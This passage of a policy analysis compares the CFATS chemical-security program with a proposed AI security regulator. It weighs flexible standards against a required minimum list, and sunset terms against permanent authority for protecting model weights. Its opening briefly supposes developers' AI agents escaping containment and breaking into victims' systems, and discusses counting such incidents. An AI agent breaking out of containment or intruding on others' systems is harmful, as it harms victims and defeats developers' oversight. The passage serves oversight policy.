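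Victims of containment failures may notice them, so officials could count confirmed break-ins by each developer's agents and compare the number with how much work the agents did. DHS had no comparable count of security failures. The break-in count would miss intrusions that nobody discovered, and it might rise simply because victims became better at detecting them.

### Flexible standards, a fixed minimum or both

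The case for performance standards is stronger for AI than it was for chemicals. Developers understand their systems better than officials do, and the best defenses may not have been invented yet. A fixed rule might force an AI developer to keep running an outdated control alongside a better one. In the chemical program, companies met flexible standards at far lower cost than DHS had expected.

Critics can reply that the same flexibility made CFATS slow and its results hard to measure. With only a dozen developers to regulate, reviews could go faster, and regular break-in tests would make results easier to measure, at least against attackers that testers can imitate. The tests would show less about whether a developer could keep out the most capable states. Under a performance standard, an official would still have to judge whether a plan was good enough to stop them, and a developer with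 better experts and more lawyers than the regulator could wear that official down.

A prescriptive minimum avoids most of that argument. An inspector can check in a day whether every employee needs a second proof of identity to log in, whether the developer has a complete list of its copies, and whether hacking tests run on a network connected to the internet. Developers could start complying before anyone had approved a plan. There is also good evidence that companies neglect even basic measures when nobody checks. Mitch and colleagues describe how the Department of Defense let contractors certify their own cybersecurity until a 2019 audit of a sample found several failures, including contractors that let staff log in with a password alone.

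Some companies would probably do only what the list requires, but that is still an improvement for a developer that would otherwise have done less. A list can also go out of date, which is a good reason to keep it short. In unusual cases, the payment card industry lets a company substitute another measure if the company can show that it achieves the same objective. An AI regulator could do the same, provided that the original requirement stays in force until the regulator accepts the substitute.

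SAFE-AI combines the two approaches, which seems best for the most capable models. A short list of required measures would apply from the first day of training, with automatic fines for violations. Each developer would also have to show that its whole security plan could stop a named kind of attacker. Testers would check that claim as far as they could, and officials would judge what testing couldn't settle. Congress would have to leave out Section 550's ban on requiring particular measures, because that ban would make a mandatory list impossible.

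Combining a list of requirements with flexible standards has drawbacks. Developers would face two sets of rules, and their lawyers would argue that meeting the list proves the plan adequate. Congress could specify in the statute that it does not. The regulator would also need staff who can judge an unusual plan, who are harder to hire than people who check a list. ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory. If Congress would not pay for such staff, the list alone would be safer than flexible standards that the regulator lacked the skill to enforce.

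The regulator could judge the mixture of a minimum list and approved plans by whether developers ever improve on the list. If, after several years, companies with approved plans did no better in break-in tests than companies that had only met the minimum, the regulator could drop the plans and save everyone the work. With so few companies, one or two unusual results could mislead, so the testers would need to repeat the comparison.

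### Permanent authority or a sunset

There is a reasonable case for an end date like the nine-year one in ARI's blueprint, because nobody knows what AI will look like by then and a regulator that can halt training has a lot of power. Companies may also accept a strict law more readily if they know Congress will have to reconsider it.

But the CFATS deadlines did not produce that kind of review. Congress repeatedly extended the program while its cyber guidance went unrevised, and the Senate committee had held no hearing on whether the program worked by the time its authority expired. Each renewal also created a chance for the program to end by accident. If each renewal had a 5 percent chance of failing, a program renewed every three years would have about a 34 percent chance of lapsing over its first eight renewals. A program with nine-year terms would need only two renewals in the same period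 and would have about a 10 percent chance of lapsing.

A lapse in the rules would probably do more damage in AI than in the chemical industry. A chemical plant's fence stays up after inspections stop, but an AI developer's defenses weaken quickly unless skilled people keep updating them, and a developer under pressure from competitors might move those people to its next product. If a thief took the model weights during the lapse, renewing the rules later would not recover them.

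Congress could make the program's legal authority permanent but require the regulator to replace the tier thresholds and the list of required measures, perhaps every two years. The old versions would stay in force until the regulator published new ones. That would avoid a gap in the rules but remove some of the pressure to finish the new versions, so the law could let developers or members of the public sue the regulator if it missed a deadline. GAO could report on the whole program every few years, and Congress could still repeal it.

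Opponents would object that agencies rarely ask for their own abolition and that Congress seldom repeals a program once companies have adapted to it. If they insisted on a sunset, Congress could extend the authority automatically for two years whenever a renewal bill had passed one chamber and was waiting in the other. The House had already passed a renewal when CFATS expired, so this rule would have kept the program running while the Senate held the hearing that Paul wanted.
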